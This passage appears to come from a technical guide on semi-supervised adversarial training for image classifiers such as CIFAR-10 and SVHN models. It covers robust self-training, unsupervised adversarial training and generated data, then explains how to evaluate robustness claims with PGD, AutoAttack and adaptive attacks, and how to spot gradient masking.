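Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "frog" 90% on the original image and 60% on the worst perturbed one. The first term is −log 0.9 = 0.11. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.23, so with the usual β of 6 the second term is 1.36. Most of the loss therefore comes from the second term, which does not use the label. If the pseudo-label were wrong, the first term would rise to 2.30 and the second would stay at 1.36. A wrong pseudo-label trains the network towards the wrong class, but it does not affect the search for the perturbation or the penalty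 for changing the prediction under it.

PGD carries out the inner maximisation, with ten steps of size 0.007 at a budget of 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The search starts from a slightly perturbed copy of the image because at x′ = x the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is exactly zero. An evaluator who writes an attack on the same divergence will also get a zero gradient if the attack starts from the image itself.

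Carmon and colleagues built each training batch from 128 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 128 pseudo-labelled images. Because there were ten times as many unlabelled as labelled images, this gave each pseudo-labelled image a weight of w = 0.1 relative to a labelled one. Training ran for 39,000 gradient steps and took 28 hours on four graphics processors. They also tried stability training, which replaces the search for adversarial perturbations with random noise and leads to provable guarantees.

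### Online targets, fixed targets and their combination

Uesato and colleagues developed a closely related method, unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), at the same time. The versions of UAT differ in the target that the network's prediction on a perturbed unlabelled image must match.

With fixed targets (UAT-FT), the target is a pseudo-label ŷ from an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images. The loss is the cross-entropy on the perturbed image:

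$$L_{\mathrm{FT}}=\mathbb E_x\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(\hat y(x)\mid x')\big].$$

UAT-FT is plain adversarial training with pseudo-labels in place of true ones. It is nearly the same as robust self-training, but it applies the label to the perturbed image, while the TRADES loss in robust self-training applies it to the clean one. A wrong pseudo-label in UAT-FT therefore also misdirects the inner search, because PGD pushes the image away from that wrong class.

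With online targets (UAT-OT), the target is whatever the network currently predicts for the clean image:

$$L_{\mathrm{OT}}=\mathbb E_x\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

The hat on θ marks a frozen copy of the weights, so training can change the prediction on the perturbed image but not the target. When Uesato and colleagues trained a network with neither a frozen copy nor a fixed target, it learnt to spread its probability evenly over all classes on unlabelled images. That prediction is perfectly stable under perturbation, but the network's test accuracy stayed close to chance.

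The combined version, UAT++, adds the two losses and gives the online one a weight of 5. It searches for the perturbed image once, using the fixed target, and uses that image in both losses. UAT++ did better than either loss alone, so most of the published results are for this version.

In all three versions, the inner search runs ten steps of PGD on a margin loss, the network's raw score for the target class minus its highest score for any other class. This margin is negative exactly when the attack succeeds. For online targets, Uesato and colleagues ran the search against the network's current top class because this worked better than maximising the divergence directly.

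### Virtual adversarial training

Online targets come from an older idea in semi-supervised learning, training a network to make consistent predictions when its input changes slightly. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) searches for the small l2 change that most alters the network's prediction and penalises the resulting divergence, without using pseudo-labels. VAT is meant to improve clean accuracy when labels are few, and a rough single-step search is good enough for that.

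Zhai and colleagues used the network's current predictions as labels for the unlabelled images and varied the number of steps in the inner search for adversarial examples. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 labels, a one-step search gave 67.1% clean accuracy and 0.1% accuracy under seven-step PGD. A seven-step search gave 60.5% clean accuracy and 33.5% under attack, compared with 30.5% under attack for adversarial training on the labelled images alone. A method described as adversarial training can therefore produce a network with almost no robustness, so the number of steps in the inner search is one of the first things to check in a new defence.

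Even with a proper inner search, VAT gains less from unlabelled images than self-training does. Carmon and colleagues applied the stability term of TRADES directly to their 500,000 unlabelled images, without pseudo-labels. This gave 56.5% accuracy under their PGD attack at 8/255, against 62.5% for robust self-training on the same architecture and 55.4% for the published TRADES network, which used no unlabelled images.

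VAT users often add a term that rewards confident predictions, to stop the network from drifting towards uniform predictions. On a smaller network, however, raising this term's weight from 0 to 0.6 and then 3 cut accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 43.4% and then 15.4%. Carmon and colleagues suspect that keeping the pseudo-labels fixed is what matters. An ordinary classifier labels CIFAR-10 images with 96% accuracy, whereas a network in the middle of robust training never becomes that accurate, so its own labels are worse to train on.

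In 2019, Najafi and colleagues proposed another variant, which replaces each pseudo-label with class probabilities weighted according to the adversarial loss.

### How well unlabelled images replace labelled ones

The best-controlled experiments keep the images fixed and change only whether training uses their labels. Uesato and colleagues kept 4,000 labels from CIFAR-10 and used up to 32,000 of the remaining training images without labels. They did the same on SVHN with 1,000 labels and 60,000 unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues kept all 73,000 labels of the core SVHN training set and removed the labels from the 531,000 extra images. The table gives accuracy under attack.

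| Experiment | l-infinity budget | Labelled images only | Plus unlabelled images | Plus the same images with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 8/255 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 0.01 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| SVHN, 73,000 labels | 4/255 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

By these figures, the unlabelled images gave 94%, 91% and 96% of the improvement that labelled ones would have. Knowing the labels added a further 0.4 to 1.8 points. In their abstract, Uesato and colleagues put the share for CIFAR-10 at over 95%, slightly more than their own numbers support.

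The conditions were favourable, however. In the large SVHN experiment, the first network mislabelled only 1.6% of the extra images, so its labels were almost the same as the true labels they were compared with. People had already screened the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images for the original dataset, rejecting line drawings and pictures with more than one object of the class. The attacks also differed in strength. Uesato and colleagues used a 20-step attack for these experiments, while Carmon and colleagues used PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts.

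Carmon and colleagues chose 4/255 for SVHN because adversarial training at 8/255 gave weak and inconsistent results, and measured accuracy there was still falling after 1,000 attack steps. Their results at 4/255 therefore can't support a claim about SVHN at 8/255.

### When the pseudo-labels are wrong

Uesato and colleagues tested the effect of wrong pseudo-labels. They trained the labelling network on between 500 and 20,000 images from one half of the CIFAR-10 training set, so that its error rate ranged from 48% down to 7%. They then trained UAT-FT on 20,000 other images, 4,000 with true labels and 16,000 with pseudo-labels.

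Accuracy under attack barely changed while the error rate of the pseudo-labels stayed between 7% and 23%. Even with 48% of the pseudo-labels wrong, the network did 6.3 points better than the best supervised baseline with the same 4,000 labels. Replacing half of the labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. Ordinary training was far more sensitive to the labelling network's mistakes, losing about 0.8 points of clean accuracy for each point of error in the pseudo-labels.

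The risk split explains most of this. A wrongly labelled image trains the network towards the wrong class, but it can still help make the network's predictions stable within the perturbation ball. The comparison slightly favours the semi-supervised method because the labelling network was trained on up to 20,000 labels that the supervised baseline did not have, though at the 48% error rate the difference was only 500 labels.

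### Adding new images from the web

Replacing labelled images with unlabelled ones saves money, but beating the best supervised networks requires images that the original dataset doesn't contain. Both groups used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures gathered by entering keywords into search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection, but most of the other images show things outside its ten classes.

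Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with eleven outputs, ten for the CIFAR-10 classes and one for everything else, and kept the 50,000 images it assigned most confidently to each CIFAR-10 class. Many of the images classified as frogs or deer showed neither animal. The classifier had learnt from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, so the 500,000 images it selected are unlabelled only in the sense that nobody checked them individually. Anyone who reports a few-label result using this set and a few hundred labels is therefore relying on many more labels than they report.

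Robust self-training on CIFAR-10 plus these images reached 89.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.5% at 8/255 under PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, settings that the group had tuned against this network. The published TRADES network scored 84.9% and 55.4%. With 20 restarts, the self-trained network's accuracy under attack fell only to 62.3%.

Part of the seven-point gap arises because the unlabelled images prevent overfitting. When Carmon and colleagues trained their own architecture on CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy peaked and then fell while clean accuracy kept rising, and they had to stop training early to reach 54.1%. This did not happen when they added the unlabelled images. Making more varied copies of the labelled images was a poor substitute. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, raised one supervised baseline from 47.5% to 51.2%, while AutoAugment, which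 applies a learned set of distortions, left it at 47.4%.

More images were not always better. A random 100,000 of the 500,000 gave about half the gain. Uesato and colleagues, who filtered the same collection by keyword and then by a classifier's confidence, saw their results get worse at the largest size:

| Training data (same architecture) | Clean | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
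| TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| UAT++ with 100,000 added | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| UAT++ with 200,000 added | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| UAT++ with 500,000 added | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

They blame the drop on off-topic images. Their keyword filter left few images of deer and frogs, and for some classes they had to repeat images to reach 50,000. Carmon and colleagues did well with 500,000 images from the same source, but they used different filters, losses and networks, so comparing the two results doesn't show what caused the drop.

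The choice of attack matters more than the size of the dataset. Adding 200,000 unlabelled images appears to improve TRADES by 5.1 points against the 20-step attack, but by only 0.8 against the MultiTargeted attack, which tries to push each image into every wrong class in turn. UAT++ moved clearly ahead only with a much deeper network (106 layers instead of 34), at 56.3% compared with 52.6%. Part of the reported benefit of unlabelled data therefore held only against a weak attack, and part of the rest came from a bigger network. The 54.1% in the experiment with 4,000 labels may be inflated too, because Uesato and colleagues reported only the 20-step attack for it.

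### Irrelevant images and leaked ones

To isolate the effect of off-topic images, Carmon and colleagues mixed their selected images with random ones from the collection, keeping the total at 500,000. In adversarial training, random images alone did no harm but brought almost no gain. The gain was noticeable when half the images were relevant, and the result was close to the best when about 80% were. Stability training tolerated off-topic images less well, and did worse than with no extra images when 20% or less were relevant.

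Uesato and colleagues compared sources of unlabelled images in the 4,000-label setting. Drawing the 32,000 unlabelled images from the web collection instead of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy under attack from 54.1% to 48.6%, which was still about 16 points higher than training without unlabelled images. Some training effort seems to be wasted on off-topic images, but moderate numbers of them rarely ruin the result.

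Leaked test images are a worse problem, because they raise the score. The web collection contains near-copies of CIFAR-10 test images. The first version of the UAT experiments removed only exact duplicates, and its robust accuracies were roughly 0.5 to 2 points higher than after a stricter search. That difference is as large as many of the improvements that robustness papers report. Carmon and colleagues removed every image within an l2 distance of 2000/255, about 7.8, of a test image. An evaluator should ask for the equivalent threshold whenever a defence uses scraped data.

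### From collected to generated images

The web collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, is no longer available from its makers, who withdrew it in 2020 after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that it used slurs as category names and contained offensive pictures. Researchers who needed more images had to look elsewhere and began generating their own.

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained generative models on the CIFAR-10 training set alone. They sampled new images from these models, pseudo-labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and trained a robust network on the original and generated images together. This is in effect robust self-training with images from a generator instead of a search engine. Their best network reached 66.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. Even crude, unrealistic samples helped somewhat, which fits the idea that such images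 mainly make the network's predictions more stable.

Better generators improved robustness further. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps, and reached 70.7% robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied how robustness grows with network size and with the amount and quality of generated data. Their best network reached about 74%, and they predicted that further scaling would level off near 90%. A small test with human viewers pointed to a similar ceiling, because some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. If that holds up, 8/255 is a somewhat less safe budget than is usually assumed.

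A generator trained only on the training set can't pick up test images from the web, which removes one source of leakage. But if the generator produces images of a requested class, it has learnt the classes from labelled images, and those labels should be counted. If a defence is said to need 4,000 labels but its generator was trained on all 50,000, the stated number is too low, as it is with the web filter.

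Training on generated data is also slow, since the inner search must run on every extra image. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) try to reduce the amount of data needed. They group the unlabelled images by the network's internal features and favour those close to a decision boundary, keeping some others so that the network doesn't overfit to hard cases. They report nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the unlabelled data and about a quarter of the running time.

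## Running the standard attacks and reading the warning signs

A first evaluation uses existing attacks, usually in order of increasing compute. It starts by measuring clean accuracy, then runs PGD, an attack with a margin loss, a targeted attack on every wrong class, and finally AutoAttack. AutoAttack contains stronger versions of the earlier attacks, but running them separately is still worthwhile because gaps between their scores can reveal faults that are not visible in the final score alone.

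### Clean accuracy and PGD

The evaluator first reproduces the published clean accuracy. A mismatch usually means the weights or preprocessing are wrong. Many networks divide pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.25 before the first layer, and the attack has to treat that step as part of the network. If the attack perturbs the rescaled values instead, a nominal budget of 8/255 allows pixel changes of only about 2/255, and the network looks far more robust than it is.

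PGD then needs a step size, a number of steps and a number of restarts. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran PGD with 100 steps and five restarts on the robust self-training network of Carmon and colleagues. The network kept 62.0% accuracy with a step size of ε/10, 61.9% with ε/4 and 63.2% with 2ε. Across all the networks they tested, plain PGD most often worked best with a step size of ε/4 and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

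The combined length of the steps must also be enough to cross the ball. Ten steps of 0.007 can change a pixel value by at most 0.07, or 18/255, which is enough for a test at 8/255 but too little for one at 32/255. Once the steps can cross the ball, a large number of them is weak evidence of a strong attack. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps don't improve the final results.

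### Margin losses

Cross-entropy can fail as a guide when the network is very confident. Write z_k for the network's raw score for class k, and p_k for the probability computed from it. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

If the true class's score is 200 higher than every other class's, each wrong class has a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic cannot represent a number that small, so it rounds to zero, the whole gradient becomes zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A designer can cause this by accident, since multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the predicted class but pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

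The Carlini–Wagner loss, from a 2017 attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, avoids probabilities altogether:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}}=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y.$$

This margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. On one CIFAR-10 network with very large scores, Croce and Hein measured 78.9% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy and 40.2% with the margin loss, using the same steps and restarts. Clean accuracy was 81.3%, so the cross-entropy attack lowered it by only 2.4 percentage points.

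The label "CW" in a results table can mean this margin loss or the original attack, which has its own search procedure, and the two can give very different results. Carmon and colleagues ran an implementation of the original attack on 1,000 test images, and the published TRADES network kept 65.0% accuracy, against 55.4% under their PGD attack. When Croce and Hein ran PGD on the margin loss against the same network, at the almost identical budget of 0.031, it kept 54.0%, so the original attack was weaker because of its search procedure rather than its loss.

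### Targeting every wrong class

An untargeted margin loss pushes up the score of whichever wrong class scores highest at the current point, relative to the true class. Suppose the network scores "dog" just below "cat" on a picture of a cat, but no allowed perturbation makes it predict "dog". The attack keeps pushing towards "dog" and stalls, even if another allowed perturbation would have made the network predict "frog".

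Sven Gowal's MultiTargeted method runs a separate attack for each wrong class t, raising z_t − z_y, and keeps the most damaging result. Uesato and colleagues ran it with 200 steps and 20 restarts per class, or 36,000 steps per image over nine wrong classes. It reduced their strongest network's accuracy to 56.3%, while untargeted PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, nearly three times as many steps, reduced it only to 60.9%. When an untargeted attack has levelled off, it is therefore better to use the remaining computing time on new targets than on more restarts.

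### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack uses fixed settings because evaluators kept choosing poor ones, and Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test for new defences. Two of its four parts use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it returns to the best point found. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so APGD explores for a long stretch first and then refines over shorter ones.

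**APGD with cross-entropy** guards against a badly chosen step size. It makes one untargeted run of 100 steps.

**APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss** also guards against badly scaled scores. With z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores, the untargeted loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

If the true class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes the Carlini–Wagner loss from −2 to −200 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

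**FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, so it doesn't depend on how a loss behaves inside a fixed ball. For each of nine target classes, it treats the boundary between that class and the true one as flat near the current point and moves towards it. It can work on networks where masking makes PGD fail, but it still needs gradients of the scores.

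**Square Attack** is a black-box attack, so it uses only the network's outputs and needs no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The table below gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under each part, at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031. The last four rows are defences that Croce and Hein took from other papers. They are the network with very large scores, a network trained with a replacement for cross-entropy, one trained with a penalty on its gradients (Jacobian regularisation), and a k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so has discontinuous outputs.

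| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Very large scores | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Replacement loss | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
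| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The three gradient attacks roughly agree on the robust self-training network. On the other four networks, at least one attack overestimates robustness by more than 35 points, and it is not always the same attack. FAB fooled the k-winners-take-all network on none of the images that the network had classified correctly.

AutoAttack's settings barely change between norms. The numbers of steps, targets and queries stay the same. APGD uses the PGD step and projection for the chosen norm, and FAB minimises the distance in that norm. The first APGD step is 2ε in both norms, which is 16/255 at the usual l-infinity budget and 1.0 at the usual l2 budget.

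The l2 and l-infinity attacks differ more in their results than in their settings. On all five CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at an l2 budget of 0.5, the targeted APGD attack alone gave the same score as the full set of attacks. The choice of loss made little difference, and Square Attack typically left the networks ten points or more above the final score. Square Attack is the only gradient-free attack in the set, so the set offers a weaker safeguard against gradient masking in l2, and an evaluator who suspects masking there should give Square Attack many more queries.

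### Rescoring the 2019 semi-supervised classifiers

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. It fell from 62.5% to 59.53% for robust self-training, but only from 56.30% to 56.03% for the 106-layer version of unsupervised adversarial training.

The smaller fall does not mean that unsupervised adversarial training gave the more stable classifier. Uesato and colleagues had already taken most of the loss by publishing a MultiTargeted score. Lining up the attacks on both networks makes this visible:

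| Attack at 8/255 | Robust self-training | Unsupervised adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step attack | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| PGD with 20 restarts | 62.3% | 61.1% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, five restarts | 61.5% | 59.9% |
| APGD, margin loss, five restarts | 60.5% | 61.1% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 59.5% | 56.3% |
| AutoAttack | 59.5% | 56.0% |

From the 20-step attack to AutoAttack, robust self-training lost 3.6 points and unsupervised adversarial training 7.6. The 20-step attack puts the second network marginally ahead, while AutoAttack puts the first ahead by 3.5 points. (The two groups' 20-step attacks differ slightly, since they disagree by half a point on the published TRADES network, so the tiny lead in the first row means nothing.)

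Targeting accounts for most of the difference. With the DLR loss, switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack lowered robust accuracy by 1.1 points for robust self-training and 5.8 points for unsupervised adversarial training. The margin loss was also the weaker loss against unsupervised adversarial training, perhaps because Uesato and colleagues used an untargeted margin loss to generate the training perturbations. A defence may be unusually good at resisting the kind of attack it was trained on, so an evaluator should look up the training attack and include others.

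The targeted APGD attack took 900 steps per image to reach 56.27%, and MultiTargeted took 36,000 to reach 56.30%. Such close agreement is fair evidence that neither attack missed many adversarial examples, though both follow the same gradients and could have missed the same ones.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking often shows in the pattern of scores. None of the signs below should occur if the gradients are a good guide to the worst image in the ball.

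A one-step attack should not beat an iterated one, because the iterated attack searches the same ball and can start with the same step, then improve on it. If accuracy is lower after one step than after twenty, the later gradients are leading the search away from adversarial examples.

For a similar reason, a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, which has the same information plus the gradients. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%, while the best gradient attack had stopped at 32.3%. The comparison should use the best white-box attack available. On the network with very large scores, for example, Square Attack beats APGD with cross-entropy by more than 30 points but loses to targeted APGD, so the problem there is the cross-entropy loss, and changing the loss fixes it.

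Very coarse steps should not work better than fine ones. With steps of 2ε, PGD jumps from one side of the ball to the other and can hardly follow the gradient. On ordinary robust networks, this leaves accuracy a point or two higher than fine steps do. On one defence that Croce and Hein tested with the DLR loss, accuracy was 54.8% with steps of ε/10 and 35.2% with steps of 2ε. They suggest that such long steps turn PGD into a partly random search, which does better than ordinary gradient steps when the loss surface is misleading. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 26.9%.

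If accuracy keeps falling as the number of attack steps grows, the search has not finished, and the measured accuracy depends mostly on when the evaluator stopped. With adversarial training on SVHN at 8/255, accuracy was still falling after 1,000 steps. The remedy is to keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy levels off, or to report that it did not.

According to Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack checks for one of these signs itself, printing a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. The k-winners-take-all network triggered this warning, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one cut the network's robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack also warns about random outputs, zero gradients and optimisation at test time, any of which can make its standard settings unsuitable.

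Finding no warning signs is much weaker evidence about a defence than finding some. Uesato and colleagues ran a gradient-free attack called SPSA on their strongest network, which kept 64.9% accuracy, compared with 61.1% under untargeted PGD. SPSA was the weaker attack, as expected. PGD restarts ended at similar losses on randomly chosen images, and plots of the loss around four images looked smooth. None of these checks pointed to a serious problem, yet the PGD accuracy was almost five points too high. The team found restarts ending at very different losses, a sign of masking, only on some of the images where MultiTargeted alone had fooled the network.

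### Raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero

Every classifier that can give more than one answer must fail at a large enough budget. At 128/255 in l-infinity, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. The classifier gives that square one label, which is correct for only one class, so its robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set can't exceed 10%. The l2 distance from any image to the grey square is at most 0.5 × √3072, or about 27.7, so the same limit applies at that l2 budget. An attack that leaves 30% accuracy at either budget has missed adversarial examples that are known to exist.

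Working attacks reduce accuracy to zero at much smaller budgets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* compared eight CIFAR-10 models, including adversarially trained ones, and iterated attacks reduced their accuracy to zero as the l-infinity budget grew. The success rate of one gradient-free attack in *BlackboxBench* (2023) rose from 27% at 1/255 to 100% at 32/255.

This test matters most for a defence whose designers report only small budgets. Suppose a classifier has 90% clean accuracy and keeps 85% at 1/255. This five-point drop could mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack hardly works, and more results from the same attack at 1/255 cannot distinguish the two. A fault is easier to notice at 8/255, where even the best published CIFAR-10 classifiers lose about 20 points and a loss of five would look suspicious. If accuracy is still 80% at 64/255, the attack is broken and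 the 85% at 1/255 is not evidence of robustness.

The step size has to grow with the budget, or PGD will fail the test because it can't reach the edge of the ball. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the attack works at small budgets. Some networks may have a loss that is flat very close to each image but has useful gradients further out, in which case the attack drives accuracy to zero at 64/255 but still misses adversarial examples at 1/255. To check for this, the evaluator can shrink perturbations found at a larger budget to fit the small one and use them as extra starting points.

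### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so part of any difference between scores is chance. If the measured accuracy is p on n randomly drawn images, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.24/10,000) = 0.49 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set and 1.55 points on 1,000 images. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 60% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true accuracy from 57% to 63%.

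If two networks' errors are independent, their squared standard errors add, so the difference between their accuracies on 10,000 images each has a standard error of about 0.7 points. It is usually somewhat smaller when both are tested on the same images, since both tend to fail on the difficult ones. Robust self-training's 3.5-point lead under AutoAttack is five times the standard error and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The TRADES result under MultiTargeted was 0.8 points higher with 200,000 unlabelled images, but that is about one standard error, too little to count as an improvement.

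Small samples also make attacks hard to compare across papers. Carmon and colleagues cite a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts that reduced the accuracy of a network pre-trained on ImageNet to 52.9%, measured on a tenth of the test set. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 54.9% on all 10,000 images. The first figure has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the gap could come from a stronger attack or from harder images. Running both attacks on the same images would distinguish between these explanations.

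The formula accounts only for the choice of test images. It leaves out variation between training runs, which Carmon and colleagues put at 0.1 points over three runs for robust self-training. It also leaves out an attack's failures, which always raise the score and don't average out with more test images.

### How RobustBench admits and ranks defences

RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted classifiers themselves, under the same conditions and at the usual perturbation budgets. Croce and colleagues require a public paper describing the method and a copy of the trained network. They may temporarily list a defence using its designers' own AutoAttack results, marked as unverified.

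They exclude three kinds of classifier:

- Networks whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs, since gradient attacks then need a hand-made substitute.
- Networks with random outputs, since robust accuracy then needs a different definition and the noise weakens standard attacks.
- Classifiers that run an optimisation for each test image, since computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive.

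In their experience, uncertified defences of these kinds often make attacks harder without adding much robustness. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard and offer to relax them once a reliable standard test exists. Robust self-training and unsupervised adversarial training meet all three conditions. Carmon and colleagues' variant of robust self-training for provable guarantees does not, because it adds random noise to the image at test time.

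RobustBench ranks entries by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated, so an outside attack can move an entry down. In April 2026, the classifier with the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, ranked second because an attack adapted to it had lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%. Robust self-training ranked 36th and unsupervised adversarial training 58th out of 99 entries. The table marks the AutoAttack result as not suspect for robust self-training and as "unknown" for unsupervised adversarial training. It also lists 28 layers for the unsupervised adversarial training network, whereas Croce and Hein list 106 for the same scores.

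The RobustBench table doesn't provide enough information to assess semi-supervised claims. It has a column for extra training data, but it doesn't record how many labels a method used, and it lists networks trained on millions of generated images as using no extra data. It covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but not SVHN, so anyone checking a few-label result on SVHN has to run the whole sequence of attacks themselves.

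## Building an attack for the particular defence

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every classifier, so the reliability of its score depends on how well its designers guessed the ways defences fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents AutoAttack as a popular response to a checklist that asks for diverse attacks, a check on convergence and adaptive attacks. AutoAttack meets the first two requirements but can't meet the third, because nobody changes it after studying the defence.

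### How far AutoAttack can be wrong

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built classifiers that look far more robust under AutoAttack than they are. They froze a trained CIFAR-10 network and put a small denoising network in front of it. They trained this front end adversarially for at most one epoch at a tiny learning rate, so it hardly altered the images. In their most extreme case, the frozen networks had already been adversarially trained at 2/255, and the classifier chose one of three front-end models at random for each query.

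At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, this classifier kept 90.8% accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, with Square Attack added. Boytsov and his co-authors then computed adversarial examples without the front ends and fed them to the full classifier, whose accuracy fell to 18.2%. They used only 500 test images, but the 99% intervals are ±2.5 and ±3.6 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

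Gradient masking and random network selection both made AutoAttack less effective. Against a single network with its front end, accuracy was 92.4% under the gradient attacks, 41.0% under Square Attack and 15.2% on transferred examples. The front end had therefore masked the gradients, although it is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow. When the defence chose among three networks at random, Square Attack lowered accuracy only from 92.4% to 90.8%. Square Attack keeps a change to the input if the network's output gets worse, and it presumably can't distinguish the effect of that change from the effect of switching networks.

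The table lists this case with four others on CIFAR-10. The second and third come from *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), and the last two come from RobustBench.

| Defence | l-infinity budget | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack | What the adaptive attack used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front ends, three networks at random | 8/255 | 90.8% | 18.2% | Transfer from the networks without front ends |
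| Rejection of uncertain images | 0.03 | 77.6% | 26.9% | A sequence of eight attacks found by a search program |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.9% | 17.7% | The same program with more time per image |
| Neural ODE | 8/255 | 71.3% | 64.2% | Transfer from the base network |
| MeanSparse | 8/255 | 75.3% | 73.1% | An approximated gradient |

The neural ODE defence adds a block that solves a differential equation, designed so that small disturbances die out. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. Both start from an already robust network that RobustBench also lists. Under AutoAttack, the neural ODE appeared to raise its base network's robust accuracy from 66.6% to 71.3%, and MeanSparse from 73.7% to 75.3%. Under the adaptive attacks, both scored below their bases. A MeanSparse version of another network fell from 72.1% under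 AutoAttack to 68.9% under adaptive attack, below its base's 71.1%.

The leading MeanSparse entry trails its base by 0.6 points, which is within sampling error. The result therefore removes the evidence that MeanSparse helps, without showing that it does harm. RobustBench doesn't flag either MeanSparse entry's AutoAttack score as potentially unreliable, so an evaluator who waited for a warning would have missed the problem.

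### Listing what the classifier computes at test time

An adaptive evaluation starts with a complete description of how the finished classifier turns pixels into a label, including any resizing, rounding, denoising, random noise, voting and rules for rejecting an image. Tramèr and colleagues began each of their thirteen attacks by reading the defence's paper for possible weaknesses, then studied the source code to find more. The code is a better guide to the classifier's behaviour because papers often leave out details that determine whether an attack works.

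Most semi-supervised classifiers have few components to attack. The network that assigned the pseudo-labels is usually absent at test time, so the evaluator need not attack it, and an image that fools only that network does not count as a success. Other parts of the training setup can remain in the finished classifier, however. Some semi-supervised methods train a student network by gradient steps and keep a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The evaluator has to attack whichever of the two makes the published predictions, because gradients from the other would give only a transfer attack, which is usually weaker.

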